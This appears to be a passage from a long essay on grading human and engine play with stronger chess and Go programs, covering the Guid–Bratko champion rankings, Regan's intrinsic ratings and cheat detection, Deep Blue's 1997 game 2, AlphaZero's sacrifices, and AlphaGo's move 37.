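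Guid and Bratko also found a correlation of 0.89 between the result of a game and the difference between the two players' average losses, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. A player can reach a winning position only if the opponent's moves lose more, by the referee's own evaluations, than the player's do. Any engine that recognises a won position near the end of a game will therefore produce a high correlation, even if it misjudges many of the moves that led there.

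Riis also raised an objection that a stronger engine would not remove. With perfect play, all moves that keep a draw are equally good, so the best choice among them depends on the mistakes the opponent is likely to make. Capablanca's simple style may have been right against opponents of the 1920s but might be less effective against modern ones.

### Results with stronger engines

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) concluded that a deeper search, a stronger program or more positions would have been unlikely to change the rankings of players whose scores were clearly different. Guid (2010) reports in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* that Crafty's ranking of the most distinctive players was nearly the same at every depth from 2 to 12 ply. Across 100 random samples of 500 positions per player, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of all combinations of sample and depth.

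Most of the other champions were hard to tell apart. The difference was statistically significant for 48 of the 91 pairs among the fourteen players. Capablanca differed significantly from all 13 others, while Anatoly Karpov, in third place, differed significantly from only two of the eleven players ranked below him. The study therefore supports a top two and a bottom two better than it supports a complete ranking.

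*Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, a 2011 paper by Guid and Bratko, used stronger engines than Crafty. In the first of its two tests, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3 graded Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz, along with a control group of more than 20,000 positions from the other champions. All three engines, at every depth, ranked Capablanca first, the control group second, Euwe third and Steinitz last. These players were the easiest to separate, so the agreement is less impressive than it would be for the champions in the middle. Depreli similarly found that two backgammon referees ranked five settings of one program in the same order.

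In the second test, Rybka 3 graded all fourteen champions. Capablanca and Kramnik stayed in first and second place at almost every depth, and Tigran Petrosian, Mikhail Botvinnik, Euwe and Steinitz kept their order. Crafty had ranked Karpov above Kasparov at every depth, but Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov higher. This reversal is unsurprising because their scores in the 2006 study were only 0.002 pawns apart.

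Fischer's result is more troubling, because it improved considerably under Rybka 3. It was already unstable with Crafty. In 2006, Fischer ranked eighth, with an average loss of 0.138 pawns. In Guid's later version, which dropped the extra ply in endgames, he fell to eleventh, with 0.154. The small sample may be one reason, since Guid had only about 600 positions for Fischer but more than 5,000 each for Karpov and Botvinnik. Guid and Bratko also considered whether an engine's style of play might favor some players, but left the question open.

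### Why the scores themselves don't carry over

The rankings were fairly stable across engines, but the average losses varied. Losses computed with Shredder were close to those computed with Crafty, while the two Rybkas produced considerably different values. An average loss of 0.13 pawns under one engine therefore can't be compared with 0.13 under another.

The engines differ in their scales and in their judgments of positions. Guid and Bratko had ten programs evaluate a position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, all at 12 ply. The results ranged from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns, and successive versions of Shredder gave −0.35 and 0.00. Part of this difference cancels out when an engine subtracts one of its own evaluations from another, but the rest remains in the scores.

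Search depth has two opposite effects on a player's measured losses. A deeper search at first reduces them because the engine recommends better moves. But evaluations of winning positions tend to grow as the search gets deeper, so missing the winning move appears to be a larger error. For this reason, Guid and Bratko recommend a fixed depth. Charles Sullivan instead limited the time per position in a 15-month computer analysis of 617,446 positions from the champions' entire careers. His ranking was somewhat different, but he also compared each player's best ten years rather than title matches, so the difference has more than one possible cause.

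The scores measure only how far a player's choices differ from the engine's, and some of that difference comes from the engine's own errors. Some readers had also misread Kasparov's 0.129 to mean that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves.

Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta had this as one of their main reservations in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*. They thought the ranking might be nearly correct, but that the evidence justified only some comparisons between pairs of players, at lower confidence. They also noted that programmers may have trained an engine on the games of past champions. Fischer's games, for example, may have helped to shape Rybka 3's evaluations. If so, that could explain part of his improvement, though nobody has shown it.

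Their other complaint was that average loss, like a simple count of agreements with the engine, ignores the alternatives a player had. Karpov shared first place at a 1979 tournament in Montreal while agreeing with the engine on only 49.9% of moves, the lowest figure of the ten players. The average in recent world championship events was 57.5%. But Karpov's choices in Montreal were less clear-cut. When Regan and colleagues took account of the moves available to him, they estimated that a player of world championship standard would have agreed with the engine on only 51.1%.

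### From move probabilities to a rating

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) rates players by comparing their moves with an engine's evaluations. The engine, Rybka 3, evaluated up to 50 legal moves in each position, and a model used those evaluations to predict how often a player of a given strength would choose each move. A player's rating, now called the Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR), is the strength that best predicts the player's actual choices.

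The method starts by rescaling the losses. In more than 150,000 games, Regan and Haworth found that average losses were larger in less balanced positions, and that players who were behind lost more than players who were equally far ahead. They therefore gave each small change in evaluation a weight of 1/(1 + |*x*|), where *x* is the current evaluation in pawns. The scaled loss of a move, written δ, is the sum of these weighted changes between the best move's evaluation and its own. A one-pawn mistake has a scaled loss of ln 2, or 0.69, in a level position and ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41, if the player was already a pawn behind.

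Two numbers describe the player. Sensitivity, *s*, reflects how well the player distinguishes between moves of similar value, and a lower *s* means finer judgment. Consistency, *c*, reflects how reliably the player avoids clearly inferior moves, and a higher *c* means fewer large mistakes. For each move *i*, the model calculates

*y*ᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/*s*)^*c*)

The best move has δ = 0 and therefore *y* = 1, and the value falls towards zero as moves get worse. If *p*₀ is the probability of the best move, the probability of move *i* is

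*p*ᵢ = *p*₀^(1/*y*ᵢ)

The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines *p*₀.

Take a player with *s* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5 who has three legal moves, with scaled losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.5:

| Scaled loss δ | (δ/*s*)^*c* | *y* | 1/*y* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.368 | 2.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 2.236 | 0.107 | 9.36 | 0.02 |

The probabilities come from solving *p*₀ + *p*₀^2.72 + *p*₀^9.36 = 1, which gives *p*₀ ≈ 0.66. The player's expected scaled loss is 0.32 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.042. For a more sensitive player with *s* = 0.05, the same moves would have probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and less than 0.001.

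A simpler model would drop the exponents and divide each *y* by the sum of all three, giving 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07 in the first example. Regan and Haworth tried this and found that raising *p*₀ to a power matched human choices better. In this example, using exponents makes the serious mistake much less likely.

To find *s* and *c*, Regan and Haworth collected more than 6,000 games between players whose ratings were both close to the same round number, such as 2400. Each rating group contained roughly 5,000 to 25,000 positions. For each position, the model's probabilities divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per move, starting with the best move. If the model is right, 30% of the segments for the moves played should fall within the first 30% of the line, counting segments that cross the boundary in part, and the same should hold for every other percentage. They chose the values of *s*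 and *c* that came closest to this. Because *c* changed little between groups, they smoothed it into a straight line across the ratings and fitted *s* again.

For games from 2006 to 2009, *s* rose from 0.080 among players rated 2700 to 0.168 among those rated 1600, with only the 1800 group slightly out of order. Over the same range, agreement with Rybka 3's first choice fell from 56.3% to 42.9%.

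The last step converts a player's *s* and *c* into one number. Different combinations can represent the same overall strength, so the method calculates the average error expected from a player with those values on a fixed set of positions. It then finds the Elo rating that corresponds to that average error.

Fitting the model to rated players also solves the problem of incompatible scales, because each engine gets its own conversion table. But it doesn't make the engine itself stronger. Regan and Haworth wanted an engine much stronger than the best humans, yet they estimated that Rybka 3 at this depth played at a level of 2650 to 2700, about the same as the best players in their sample.

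### Ratings in the 1970s and the 2000s

Many chess players believe that ratings have become inflated, so that a rating of 2600 today represents weaker play than it did in the 1970s. If so, *s* should have risen among players with the same rating. Regan and Haworth found little change:

| Elo rating | *s*, 1976–1979 | *s*, 1991–1994 | *s*, 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | – | 0.084 | 0.080 |
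| 2600 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| 2500 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| 2400 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| 2300 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| 2200 | – | 0.122 | 0.120 |

They concluded that there had been little or no inflation, and perhaps some deflation, but the direction depends on the players' rating level. On the 2006–2009 scale, players rated 2500 and 2600 in the 1970s come out 20 to 50 points higher, which suggests slight inflation. Those rated 2300 and 2400 come out about 25 to 55 points lower, which suggests deflation. The paper gives no margins of error for *s*, so these differences may not be meaningful.

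Only Fischer and Karpov had ratings above 2700 in the 1970s, while 30 or more players usually did in the 2000s. Regan and Haworth reasoned that if ratings had not inflated, these modern players must be better than everyone in the 1970s except Fischer and Karpov. There were too few games at the 2700 level in the 1970s to test this directly.

A later study compared players across a longer period. Friedel (2017), in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, reports that the AI researcher Jean-Marc Alliot used 640 processors to analyse more than two million positions from 26,000 games by world champions since Steinitz. Alliot used the results to predict the scores of matches that could never take place. For example, he predicted that Magnus Carlsen would beat Vasily Smyslov, champion in the 1950s, by 57 to 43, a difference of only about 49 Elo points.

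### Go professionals before and after 2016

Chess engines improved gradually, so no single date marks when players began learning from them. The change is much easier to date in Go, where professionals had no superhuman program to learn from until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Within a few years of that match, they could study with free ones.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, PNAS, 2023) studies how professional Go players learn, using more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. A superhuman program graded each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning. This required simulating 58 billion game patterns, or about 10,000 per decision.

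Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more novel moves, meaning moves not seen in earlier games, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. But a novel move could still have been copied from a program, because it counts as novel the first time a professional plays it.

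Winning chances are also a limited measure of quality because a careless move that gives away five points of territory may hardly affect the result when a player is far ahead. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, therefore measured each move by how much it changed the estimated final score. This method counts all five lost points, which makes it useful for analysing a player's accuracy in detail. However, it also penalises a leader who deliberately gives up a few points to make the win safer. Guid and Bratko avoided this problem in chess by leaving out decided positions.

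Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also used a program to assess itself by measuring how much its search added to the neural network's first suggestions. If the search rarely changes those suggestions, the network is probably strong. But the search may also leave a suggestion unchanged because it fails to correct a mistake, so this measure can't reveal errors that the network and the search share.

### When players learn from the referee

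A player who studies with engines will start to choose the moves engines choose. Some of those moves are better than what the player would have found alone, and a referee should reward them. But the player may also adopt the engine's mistakes, and a similar engine used as referee will reward those too.

The 2006 accuracy model can show how much this matters. Suppose a player copies the referee's choice on 27% of moves and otherwise plays independently, finding the best move 70% of the time. If the referee is also right 70% of the time, copying leaves the player's true accuracy at 70%. But the player's measured accuracy rises from 49.9% to 63.4%, about what an independent player would score by finding the best move 90% of the time.

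With a referee that is right 95% of the time, the same amount of copying raises the player's true accuracy to about 77%. The measured accuracy is then less than 3 points higher than that of an independent player who is equally good, compared with 13.5 points in the first case. In general, the undeserved part of the score is

*k* × (1 − *q*² − (1 − *q*)²/*n*)

where *k* is the share of copied moves. It shrinks towards zero as the referee approaches perfection. A weak referee can therefore rank players who make their mistakes independently of it, but it can't fairly rank players who have learned from it or from a similar engine. For them, the referee has to be strong.

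The study of the champions gives mixed evidence on imitation. A reader whose letter appeared alongside Riis's review suggested that Kramnik, who came second, might be the first computer-trained world champion. But Capablanca, who came first, died before chess engines existed, so a player can score well without having studied with one.

Regan and Haworth's figures allow a better test of whether players had come to resemble engines. Engines were of little use to masters in the late 1970s but were standard training tools by 2006. If players had come to play more like engines, those with the same rating should have agreed with Rybka 3 more often in the later period. Agreement with its first choice rose from 53.0% to 54.2% among players rated 2600, and from 52.5% to 53.1% among those rated 2500. At 2300 and 2400, it rose by 0.3 percentage points or less.

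These changes are small, but they don't rule out imitation. A general improvement in skill would also have raised agreement at a fixed rating, because ratings only compare players with one another, while rating inflation would have lowered it. Either all three effects were small or they partly cancelled out. The same uncertainty applies to the conclusion that ratings had not become inflated.

A more direct test would use positions where an older training engine and a much stronger later one disagree. If players who grew up with the older engine repeat its mistakes more often than equally rated players from earlier decades, they learned those mistakes from it. Neither Guid and Bratko nor Regan and Haworth tried this.

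In an April lecture, *Chess Research and Public Interests*, Regan (2026) reanalyzed the 1979 Montreal tournament, this time with Stockfish 11. The tournament as a whole had an IPR of 2575 ± 50, while today's leading players regularly exceed 2800. Stockfish 11 is so much stronger than any human that copying its mistakes should account for little of that gap. But much of the improvement may come from memorizing engine moves, especially in the opening, which improves play without showing that the player could have found those moves.

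Single performances remain hard to compare. Karpov and Tal shared first place in Montreal with IPRs of 2625 ± 155 and 2730 ± 185. The 105-point gap is less than half the combined margin of about 240. Their styles do differ in the model, with Karpov having better sensitivity and Tal better consistency.

Regan now also uses resemblance to an engine as something to measure in its own right. The work began in 2006, when Kramnik's opponent in the world championship, Veselin Topalov, and his team accused Kramnik of using a computer. A player who secretly receives engine moves will agree with the engine more often than the player's rating predicts. The current model calculates the expected number of agreements and expresses the excess as a *z*-score:

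*z* = (actual agreements − expected agreements) / standard deviation

If the model gives a player a 55% chance of matching the engine in each of 200 positions, the expected number of matches is 110, with a standard deviation of about 7. A player with 130 matches has a *z*-score of 2.8, before correcting for the fact that consecutive moves are often part of one plan. Regan calculates similar scores for the average scaled loss and for agreement with any move that ties for best. The model's third parameter, *h*, reflects how easily a player is drawn to moves that look good only in a shallow search.

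A player can get a high score without cheating. In 2009, the grandmaster Shakhriyar Mamedyarov accused an opponent of playing Rybka's moves, but Regan and colleagues found that most of those moves were fairly obvious. They consider such statistics useful for alerting officials during a tournament, but not decisive evidence in court.

The result also depends on which players the model uses as its baseline. Regan trained it on in-person games from 2010 to 2019, when serious players already studied with engines, so ordinary engine study should not look suspicious. But players' habits keep changing, and Regan is now retraining the model on games played since January 2025.

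## Deep Blue's 1997 moves and AlphaZero's sacrifices under later chess engines

A verdict on one famous move is more vulnerable to the judging engine's mistakes than an average over thousands of moves, because it depends entirely on how the engine evaluates that position and its alternatives. Two of the most closely examined moves in chess come from the six-game match in May 1997 in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, 3½ to 2½. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Kasparov never recovered from the shock of game 2.

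### The pawns Deep Blue left alone

Deep Blue had the white pieces in that game and could play 36.Qb6, attacking Black's weak pawns with the queen. Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, explains that Kasparov liked to offer computers such pawns. The programs of the time were greedy, and a program that took the pawns let him steer the game.

Grandmaster John Nunn described the trap in notes he wrote at the time. After 36.Qb6 Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6, Black is two pawns down but can activate his pieces with 38...e4 (the dots mark a move by Black). Nunn added that most programs, including Fritz and Hiarcs, immediately took the pawns. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5 axb5 and played 37.Be4. The bishop blocked Black's e-pawn, Black got no counterplay, and Kasparov resigned eight moves later.

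Kasparov suspected that a grandmaster had helped the machine. Soon afterwards, he wrote in *Time* magazine that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" and that no other program in the world could yet evaluate the position correctly, as quoted in *Deep Blue*, an online discussion of the game.

But the other programs were poorly suited to this purpose. At the match, the organizers used Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, to analyze the games for the audience. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a 1997 report by Jonathan Schaeffer and Aske Plaat, notes that Fritz's evaluations differed greatly from those of the experts, particularly in game 1. A stronger computer could still have found a move that Fritz missed.

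### Best, good enough, or successful

People who praise a move may mean that it was best, that it was good enough, or that it worked. A move is best if no alternative has a higher value. It is good enough if it preserves the result the position allowed, so a won position stays won. It worked if the player went on to win, or to save a bad position.

All winning moves are equally good under perfect play, and engines rank them only by their own estimates, so which one is "the best" depends on the engine. It is possible in principle to prove that a move was good enough to win. Whether it worked in the game depends partly on the opponent.

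Engines have disagreed about the best 36th move. The evaluations below are in pawns, and positive numbers favor White:

| Program | Year | Preferred move | Evaluation | Depth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz 9 | 2006 | 36.Qb6 | +1.04 | 24 ply | 21 hours |
| Deep Shredder 9 | 2006 | 36.Qb6 | +0.52 | 29 ply | 47 hours |
| Komodo 8 | 2015 | 36.axb5 | +0.84 | 29 ply | 2¼ minutes |
| Experimental network with Stockfish's search | 2025 | 36.axb5 | +0.94 | 25 ply | 1.6 seconds |

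The first two results come from Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*. Shredder ranked Deep Blue's move second and Fritz ranked it fourth. Mader found this odd because both engines had examined at least as many positions as Deep Blue. Deep Blue examined roughly 55 billion positions in almost seven minutes, compared with 74 billion for Fritz and 65 billion for Shredder.

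However, Fritz's assessment of the pawn captures changed as it searched deeper. At 15 ply it valued 36.Qb6 at +2.00. At 18 and 19 ply its main line still took the pawn on a6, but Black now answered with ...e4, the reply Nunn had expected. From 20 ply on, the line brought the queen back instead, and the value settled near +1.04. Fritz still chose 36.Qb6 over Deep Blue's move, but its final line followed Deep Blue's plan. That line, 36.Qb6 Qe7 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qf2 axb5 39.Be4, leads to a position that differs from the one in the game only in where Black's queen and one rook stand.

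Silver reached a similar conclusion with Komodo 8. Houdini 4 and Stockfish 6 also chose 36.axb5, but in Komodo's analysis, 36.Qb6 was also sound if White followed it with 37.Be4. Searching to 31 ply, Komodo evaluated the position after 36...Rd8 37.Be4 at +0.97 for White against the best defense and +1.80 against a weaker one. Even in Nunn's line, White's real mistake was taking the pawn on move 38, since 38.Qc6 would have given White +1.82.

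The most recent result in the table comes from *Hi... I'm working on engine research* (FireDragon761138, 2025). The developer annotated the game using a network trained on games by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural network program, and searched up to 10 million positions per move. One ply earlier, the same program had predicted 36.Qb6, with an evaluation of +1.14. Deep Blue's 36th move was therefore strong and may have been the best, but White had another move about as good.

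Deep Blue's 37th move, 37.Be4, is more plausibly the only good one. In December 2021, a user of the *Deep Blue* discussion reported that Stockfish 14.1 valued it at +2.28, the queen move 37.Qb6 at +0.64, and the next two candidates at exactly zero. These numbers predate Stockfish's 2022 change of scale, so +2.28 isn't comparable with the figures in the table, but Deep Blue's move still ranks first by a wide margin.

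### Kasparov's apology

Kasparov withdrew the accusation in his memoir *Deep Thinking* (2017). In a passage quoted by the forum user dkl in *Deep Blue*, he wrote that he owed the Deep Blue team an apology. He said that within five years commercial engines on ordinary servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves, and that the engine on his laptop slightly favored 37.Be4 in less than ten seconds.

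The five-year figure is too generous if 36.axb5 counts among the best moves, since Mader's engines rejected it nine years after the match. But the claim that no other program could find 37.Be4 may have been wrong from the start. The same user ran Rebel 8.0, released in 1996, for an hour in an emulator on a modern computer, and it chose 37.Be4, though an old version of Fritz did not. It's unclear how long Rebel would have needed on 1996 hardware.

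A later engine that chooses the same move shows that a computer can find it, which removes Kasparov's reason for suspicion. But this can't settle whether IBM cheated, because it doesn't show how the move was chosen in 1997. Deep Blue's own logs are the best evidence of that.

### The position Kasparov resigned

Deep Blue's last move in game 2 was 45.Ra6, attacking Black's queen. Kasparov resigned, and that same day someone posted a message online titled "Kasparov misses a draw with Qe3!"

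The move 45...Qe3 gives up the bishop on d6 to threaten perpetual check, an endless series of checks that draws the game. The Independent described some of the first analysis. After 46.Qxd6 Re8, one computer's analysis gave 47.h4, which wins for White if Black takes the white bishop. Further work found the reply 47...h5, which prepares a saving check on g4 many moves later. Two days after the game, C. J. Tan of the Deep Blue team announced that Deep Blue had analyzed 45...Qe3 for several minutes and evaluated it as a draw.

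Later analysts did not all agree that the position was a draw. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, recalled in the *Deep Blue* discussion that several people had run every computer they had all night to convince everyone that it was. At least two programs found the draw, after almost 24 hours. Uri Blass, another participant, thought those programs were wrong. An evaluation of zero can mean that an engine has found a forced repetition or that it rates the two sides as equal. Blass suspected the second, because material was level and White still had a positional advantage.

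In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)* (2017), Tsvetkov argued that White still wins in at least 90% of lines. Two other users played Black against Tsvetkov, with takebacks allowed, and both drew. They also disagreed about a possible pawn ending. One copy of Stockfish 8 gave White about +10 after one second, while another gave 0.00 at 39 ply. One user accused the other of entering the wrong position, so the engines may not have caused the discrepancy.

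FireDragon761138's program also rates 45.Ra6 as a mistake, giving +0.84 after that move, compared with +2.69 for exchanging queens with 45.Qxb6. This was Deep Blue's largest error in the annotated part of the game, which starts at move 17. An evaluation of +0.84 doesn't rule out a draw, and the program's main line follows one of the drawn variations from 2017 almost exactly until White's 57th move. The evidence favors the draw, although the evaluation rests on only 10 million positions and a few drawn games aren't a proof.

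If so, 45.Ra6 was neither the best move nor good enough to force a win, but Kasparov resigned after it. Deep Blue had played well before that, but much of its advantage came from two inaccurate replies by Kasparov. The program evaluated the position after 37.Be4 at about +1.2 for White with the best defense. His 37...Rxa2 raised White's advantage to +2.15, and his 39...Rc7 raised it from +1.99 to +3.11.

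### Deep Blue's logs beside Komodo 8

IBM took about three years to publish the logs of Deep Blue's calculations, a delay Mader found suspicious. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked with the team, replied to such doubts in a comment on Silver's article. He said that IBM had given him copies of the logs in 1997, and that every move played appears in them as the machine's preferred choice just before it moved. Another reader objected that IBM could have edited the logs.

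Silver (2015), in *Komodo 8*, compared Deep Blue's logs from game 5 with a modern engine's analysis. The logs show what Deep Blue was considering when it chose a move, which a later engine can't reconstruct from the moves alone.

Kasparov had also been outraged by 11...h5, an unusual pawn advance that he took as another sign of human help. The log shows that Deep Blue preferred castling until its search reached a depth of 10 ply. It then valued castling at −0.15 from its own point of view and 11...h5 at −0.05, a tenth of a pawn better, and switched. Komodo also chose 11...h5 at first, with White ahead by 0.33. After more than 15 minutes it preferred a queen move, with an almost identical evaluation of 0.34.

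Both machines also rated kingside castling as Kasparov's best choice at move 18. Deep Blue predicted that he would castle and evaluated its own position at −0.43. When Kasparov moved a bishop instead, Deep Blue's evaluation improved to −0.12.

Deep Blue and Komodo disagreed about 29...Qg6, the move Deep Blue played, which offered an exchange of queens and led to a lost position. Deep Blue had considered four moves. When its time ran out, it valued 29...Qg6 at +0.16, the rook move 29...Rd7 at +0.05 and a king move at −0.01. Of the four, Komodo rated only 29...Qg6 as a serious mistake. It rated 29...Rd7 as almost equal, with White ahead by 0.10 at 27 ply.

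Kasparov then missed a win at move 44 by playing a knight to f4, which let Deep Blue draw. Komodo rated the check 44.Rg7+ higher, at +1.17. That score alone doesn't prove a win, but the evaluations rose to +2.53, +3.46 and +5.19 as Silver followed the variations further. Nunn sensed in 1997 that this was the critical moment and suggested a rook move, but he didn't find the exact continuation.

Deep Blue failed to detect the danger either. It predicted a different knight move and evaluated the position as about level, so comparing Kasparov's move with Deep Blue's analysis would not have revealed the missed win. The match stood at 2–2. A win would have put Kasparov 3–2 ahead with one game left, so he could not have lost the match.

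Silver concludes that Deep Blue made few serious mistakes even by modern standards. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, more than Komodo does on a desktop computer. Komodo is stronger because of its software, mostly through many small differences in evaluation that add up over a game. Average loss, the measure used to compare whole careers, can therefore distinguish two engines that agree on most of the famous moves.

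### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Deep Blue had surprised its opponents by declining material, whereas AlphaZero's surprising moves were sacrifices. AlphaZero, developed by DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its first match against Stockfish, published in December 2017, drew criticism because Stockfish had only one minute per move.

Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, reports on a longer match that answered this objection. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It scored 57.5% of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 52 Elo points by the rating formula. The result against Stockfish 9 was nearly identical.

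AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's time, but fell behind when it had a thirtieth. The DeepMind researchers pointed to several games in which AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for long-term advantages, and took this as a sign that it judged positions more flexibly than earlier engines.

AlphaZero isn't public, so nobody outside DeepMind can measure newer engines against it directly. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) cites a rating of about 3544 for Stockfish 14 in December 2021. Stockfish has since reached version 19, which is therefore probably much more than 52 points stronger than the version AlphaZero beat.

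### A rook sacrifice that Stockfish was slow to understand

Several engines have evaluated one sacrifice from this period, which appears in *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero by grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. While analyzing one of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, Sadler examined a sharp line of the Nimzo-Indian Defense. Black's bishop captures a pawn on g2, then a rook on h1, and retreats to b7. Meanwhile, White takes a knight on f6 and brings the queen out to g4. The key position arises after 13...Re8.

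White has given up a rook and two pawns for a knight, a deficit of 350 to 400 centipawns by the usual piece values. In return, White has a pawn on f6, deep in Black's position, and several pieces aimed at the king.

Sadler first played 14.Nf4 here against Stockfish, and the game ended in a draw. AlphaZero preferred 14.Qh4 and gave White an expected score of 77.3%. If White never lost from this position, this score would mean winning about 55% of games and drawing the rest. On Stockfish's current scale, it corresponds to an advantage slightly above 1.00.

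Stockfish 9 rated White's chances much lower. Sadler recalls in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that it evaluated Black's position as perfectly defensible until it had searched to a high depth. He noticed that it was especially slow to find the plan in which White sacrifices the bishop on g6, lines up queen and rook on the h-file, and threatens mate on h8. A plan like this gives White an advantage only after many moves, so the engine has to search deeply before its evaluation rises.

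In early 2021, the line was a set opening in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, between Stockfish and Leela. By then, Stockfish used a neural network to evaluate positions. Each program played White once, and both chose 14.Qh4 and won. Leela's agreement with AlphaZero is less surprising because Leela was built to reproduce AlphaZero's approach. Stockfish's choice is better evidence because Stockfish works so differently from AlphaZero.

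But even the newer Stockfish, playing Black, was slow to detect the danger. After its 25th move it still put White's advantage at only 0.40. This evaluation rose to 2.13 after White's 28th move, and Leela then won easily.

These results support AlphaZero's judgment that White's attack is worth more than the missing material. White's two wins show that the sacrifice worked against two strong opponents, although a better defense might exist. Sadler's draw with 14.Nf4 shows that the attack doesn't win by itself. The results don't show that the sacrifice was best, because nobody compared it with quieter moves earlier in the line.

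If an analyst in 2018 had checked AlphaZero's evaluation with Stockfish 9 at an ordinary depth, the engine would have wrongly judged it far too optimistic. A deeper search corrected the error here, but that doesn't always happen. In game 49 of the same final, Leela moved its king to h8, a serious mistake that allowed a winning attack. When Sadler had it search the position again, it still chose that move, however deep it searched.

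## AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78 after ten years

Two moves from the 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol became famous. Commentators first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 was a mistake, and later celebrated it as genius. Lee's move 78 in game 4 led to his only win of the match, and professionals called it divine. Analysis with newer programs has since weakened the reputations of both moves.

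Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 board, with Black moving first. Once placed, stones don't move, but a player can capture a stone or connected group by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, and in this match White received 7.5 extra points for moving second.

Territory is easiest to enclose near the edge, while stones further in have more influence over the center. Players count lines from the edge and make most of their early moves on the third and fourth.

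### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

AlphaGo had the black stones in game 2. Lee had a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo placed its 37th move diagonally next to it on the fifth line, at P10. (Letters mark the columns from left to right, leaving out I, and numbers mark the rows from the bottom.) This kind of move, called a shoulder hit, stops the opponent from expanding towards the center from that stone, but lets them push along underneath and take territory at the side. Shoulder hits usually target stones on the third line. Against a stone on the fourth line, the opponent gets more territory, and players had traditionally considered that too much to give up.

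Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating for DeepMind, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, assuming someone had entered the wrong point. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

Move 37 also supported two earlier moves. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, noted that AlphaGo's 15th move was a threat that players usually save until much later in the game. AlphaGo added another stone at move 29, and the shoulder hit at move 37 then made both moves work, eventually bringing in about ten points of territory. Grading only move 37 with an engine doesn't test whether those earlier moves were good.

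After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37, at P10, at 1 in 10,000. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, explains in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that AlphaGo's policy network learned to imitate the preferences of human experts. The search starts from those preferences but can depart from them if it finds moves that lead to better results. The estimate presumably came from this network, so it reflects human habits rather than the quality of the move. By this estimate, a player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have been about 30 times as likely to play P10 as a human expert.

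### Move 37 in KataGo's evaluation

Wu reports that a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a policy prior of about 25%, or 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure. But the two numbers measure different things. KataGo's network learned from games against itself, so its prior predicts which moves KataGo's own search will favor. The higher figure therefore means that a program trained without human games rates the move as an obvious candidate before any search. It doesn't mean that the move became 2,500 times better or that modern professionals would play it a quarter of the time.

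Wu thinks calculation would not help much anyway, because the likely continuations are easy to see and the hard part is judging whether the resulting positions will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves. Wu considers this judgment a superhuman form of the intuition that lets a top professional find moves a strong amateur would miss, not a different kind of thinking.

Wu also considers Lee's reply sound and says that Lee, like AlphaGo, had other moves about equally good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)*, a KataGo review published in December 2019, is consistent with this. Move 37 was not KataGo's first choice, because KataGo would have made another exchange (a move and the opponent's expected answer) before playing the same shoulder hit. The review doesn't include how much the exchange would gain, but Wu's account suggests that the gain is small.

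Both verdicts come from KataGo, which combines neural networks and search much as AlphaGo did, so some of the agreement may reflect this similarity. But the two programs learned differently. AlphaGo started from human games, in which this move was extremely rare, so KataGo's favorable evaluation of it can't have come from the same games. KataGo is also well suited to evaluating this position, which involves long-term judgment without sharp tactics.

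### Whether move 37 decided the game

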